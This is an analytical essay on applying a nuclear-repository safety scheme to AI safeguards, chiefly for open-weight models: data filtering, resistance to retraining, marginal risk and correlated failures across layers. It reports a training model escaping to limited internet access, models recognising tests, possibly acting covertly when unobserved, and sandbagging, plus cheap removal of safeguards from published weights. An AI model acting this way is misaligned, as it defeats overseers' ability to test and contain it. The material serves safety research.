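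OpenAI tests containment by having its strongest models continually try to escape from its research systems. On 20 September 2026, a model in training nevertheless gained limited internet access through a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control room that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Under the August rules, if the second half-hour starts when the alert goes out, a model could keep running for about an hour after a monitor first flagged it.

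## Whether each AI safeguard could be given a function, an indicator and a criterion

Classifiers, account bans and OpenAI's control room depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change the model. An open-weight model is the closest AI equivalent of a sealed repository, because its safeguards have to work without the developer's involvement. SKB could still dig up a canister at some cost, but no developer can recall the copies of a published model. If SKB's scheme of functions, indicators and criteria can transfer to AI, it should be useful for open-weight models.

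Publishing a model's weights removes several safeguard layers at once. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could find and ban accounts that had misused Claude partly because it runs the model itself. The developer of a published model sees no requests and has no accounts to ban. Refusal training stays in the weights, but RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that people who hold the weights can remove safeguards of this kind at little cost.

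The remaining safeguards are the gaps in what the model learned and the developer's decision whether to publish it. These suggest three functions: the model should lack hazardous knowledge, still lack it after someone retrains the model, and add little to the tools attackers already have.

### Lacking hazardous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage.

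O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a four-option exam on biology facts that stand in for knowledge about weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this exam, against 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a fill-in version, which scores each answer separately so that the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the fill-in version, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. Filtering lowered the score on the cleaned-up multiple-choice version by less than the best safeguards applied after training did.

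The fill-in score could serve as the indicator, with chance-level performance as the criterion. Chance is a natural limit, as zero is for copper thickness, so nobody has to negotiate its value.

A weaker filter may do almost nothing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data for its open-weight model gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. It found little difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. A developer who reported only the reduction in biology data would have claimed a layer of protection with little visible effect.

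### Resisting retraining

Someone with the weights can train the model further on the material that the filter removed. A suitable indicator is how much of this training the model needs to perform as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models substantially resisted such training throughout 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. They added that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands.

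Newer methods raise the figure for small models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. It filtered out medical documents, then after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to match an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The larger amount is still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model.

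Filtering can also look much stronger than it is if a developer picks the wrong measure. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Before any retraining, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as poorly as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. In the retraining test, however, undoing the token filter took only 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

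Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less retraining, as a share of their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the opposite in models trained on protein sequences. This may be because they gave every model the same amount of training, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. The largest model in these studies has 6.9 billion parameters, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

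In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left their other abilities largely intact. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took $47 to $79 of computing time. The researchers estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable data were available.

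That proviso may provide most of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good data to become the main obstacle for an attacker, and note that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects the result of the retraining.

### Adding little to existing tools

A model with dangerous knowledge may still add little risk if equally capable models are already available. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before releasing gpt-oss whether attackers could retrain the model to reach the High level of the company's Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

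Wallace and colleagues acted as the attacker. They assumed an opponent with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, and used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Testing the model as released would have been misleading, because on one set of biology questions it scored zero by refusing to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts.

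The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on nearly all of OpenAI's own biology tests. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so their comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

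Unlike copper thickness, an indicator based on a comparison has the weakness that its reference point moves. If five releases in a row each score 4 points above the best earlier model, every one may pass as a small step, but together they add 20 points. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn about this accumulation in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* and advise developers to review the trend across releases. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level, is therefore necessary as well.

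### The three functions in one table

Tse and colleagues, from the research organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The criteria in this table are examples of what a developer could adopt.

| Function | Indicator | Possible criterion | Evidence | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack hazardous knowledge | Score on a fill-in test | No better than chance | O'Brien and colleagues: chance level. Wallace and colleagues: halving biology data had little effect | Find out what the filter let through; retrain from scratch, or assume the model has the knowledge |
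| Resist retraining | Cost of computing, data and skill needed to match an unfiltered model | Ten times the attacker's budget | O'Brien and colleagues: substantial resistance over 305 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi: 2.09 million, against 0.10 million with filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues: $47 to $79 of computing | Give the filter no credit until further analysis supports it |
| Add little to existing tools | Lead over the best open rival, with both models retrained | Within the test's margin of error, and below a fixed limit | Wallace and colleagues: 3 to 5 points above a rival that they had not retrained | Withhold the weights, or admit only vetted users |

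The criterion for retraining shows how such a table would work. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000, so undoing the filter should cost at least ten times that, or $300,000. Computing would account for less than $100 of the actual cost. Even if an attacker had to spend as much on data as WMDP cost to make, the total would be about $200,000, and the filter would fail the criterion.

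Under SKB's rule, a missed criterion calls for analysis. The analysts would have to estimate what usable data would cost and whether a novice would have the skill to train a model. They might conclude that the filter stops this novice even though it missed the criterion. The filter would offer little protection against the opponent in OpenAI's tests, who has a budget of millions, and the decision to publish the model would then depend on how much it adds to existing tools.

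Developers have to do this analysis before publication. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can release a green model in full. A yellow model needs restrictions, such as staged release or access for vetted researchers only. Developers suspend the release of a red model. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the rest of society has to respond, for example by screening DNA orders, as RAND recommends.

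Some companies already release models in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) sets out a similar policy, in which the company repeatedly chooses the most open option the evidence supports, considering both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it.

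### What the scheme would add

Naming a safeguard's function requires a developer to say what the safeguard is for, which determines how to test it. The function of filtering training data is to keep certain knowledge out of the model, and the gpt-oss comparison shows that a developer can do some filtering without achieving much of that function.

A claim is easier to dispute if it states a margin. A reviewer would find it hard to argue with "filtering makes the model tamper-resistant", but if the claim is that undoing the filtering costs ten times the attacker's budget, the reviewer can question the cost, the budget or the factor of ten.

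SKB also examines the loss of each barrier function in turn, and AI testers have begun to do something similar. In late 2026, SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, before its release. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers received versions with all safeguards on, with the outer biological classifiers off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

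In a test about evading biological screening, the model refused every request when all safeguards were on. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, so its own refusal training was contributing little. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the complete system would have missed the fault because the classifiers masked it.

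Testing the effect of removing a layer is much easier in AI than in a repository. SKB can only calculate what a missing buffer would do over a million years, but a developer can switch off a classifier and measure the result within days.

### Objections to the transfer

SKB can set an upper limit on copper corrosion because sulphide corrodes copper only as fast as groundwater delivers it. No comparable limit applies to attackers, who look for the weakest point in a safety case. O'Brien and colleagues accept that tests like theirs show only a lower bound on what a better attack could achieve. A developer can respond by testing against a stronger opponent than it expects, as OpenAI did, and by allowing for deterioration, as SKB does. If the resources needed for an attack halved every year, a tenfold margin would disappear in a little over three years. These measures work only until attackers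 find a method that needs far fewer resources, and a developer cannot later repair every copy of a published model.

The link between a test score and actual harm is also much weaker than the link between sulphide and copper loss. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, points out that information is one small step on a long path to a biological attack, and that the risk of the whole path is "really hard to test". Using numbers can hide this weakness. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assigns open weights twice the exposure of a model that the public can use through a company's servers, and applies the same factor to every type of attacker. The factor is an assumption, and measuring it would require data, such as on identity checks and jailbreaks, that nobody has yet assembled for the purpose.

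SKB also has functions without numerical criteria, such as keeping the copper's hydrogen content low. The missing link matters less for a test of what a model doesn't know than for a test of what it can do. If an attack requires certain knowledge and the model lacks it, the model cannot supply it, whatever the other steps are. This conclusion fails if the test omits something the attacker needs, or if the attacker can give the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information included with the question.

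Some AI models can tell when they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, trained models not to act covertly. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert action less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release harder.

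A model that recognised a test could in principle hide its knowledge by answering badly. Retraining tests offer some protection because they reward the model for scoring higher, which counteracts any tendency to hold back. O'Brien and colleagues cite several researchers who argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that an ability is absent. The possibility that a model recognises the test remains a serious objection to tests of how it chooses to behave, as opposed to what it knows. Filtering is also a poor remedy for bad behaviour, since O'Brien and colleagues found that it seemed to suppress precise scientific knowledge but not tendencies such as producing toxic text.

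A score that becomes a target can be gamed. The 46% score from picking the longest answer shows that an exam can measure something other than knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* has a less obvious weakness of this kind, since the team drew the filter's keywords from documents in the same WMDP project as the exam. Hazardous material missing from that project could escape both the filter and the test. Developers can reduce this risk by having outsiders write the tests and keeping the questions secret, although a developer that sees its score after each attempt can still gradually adapt to them.

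The last difficulty applies only to published models, which other people can modify. An assessment has to cover every version that someone could plausibly make, including combinations with search tools. Ordinary modifications may do no harm. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the hazardous knowledge did not return. Deliberate modification is less well understood because most research has covered only retraining, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). It names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had published tests of hostile retraining before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a modified model's worst behaviour.

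### When one cause defeats several layers

A table with one row per function can make the layers look more independent than they are. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each layer's misses have one shared cause, such as a trick that works on all three. That cause defeats every layer in 5% of attempts. In the remaining 95%, each layer misses about 5.3% independently:

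0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

About 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed instead of one, though each layer's own score is unchanged. Even if only a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause, about 1.1% of attempts get through, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers.

The shared cause also determines which improvements are worth making. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness, or halving the independent misses of any one layer, would leave the combined miss rate at about 5%. Removing half of the shared cause would lower it to about 2.5%, even if the misses from that half became independent.

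SKB's corrosion calculation has the same structure, with fast-flowing water as the shared cause. SKB can calculate the overlap because it can model the flow through each hole. An AI developer may not know the shared cause until an attacker finds it.

Experiments suggest that combining two layers helps up to a point. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts how a model processes harmful topics, to filtering. Circuit breaking stopped the model from using hazardous text supplied with a question, which filtering could not do, and the combination withstood several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But none of the defences they tested withstood retraining and supplied text together.

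For a published model, possession of the weights is a shared cause of failure for all the remaining technical safeguards, because they are all in the weights. A developer could give each safeguard its own function, indicator and criterion, but it would also have to attack all the safeguards together and set a criterion for the share of attempts that succeed.
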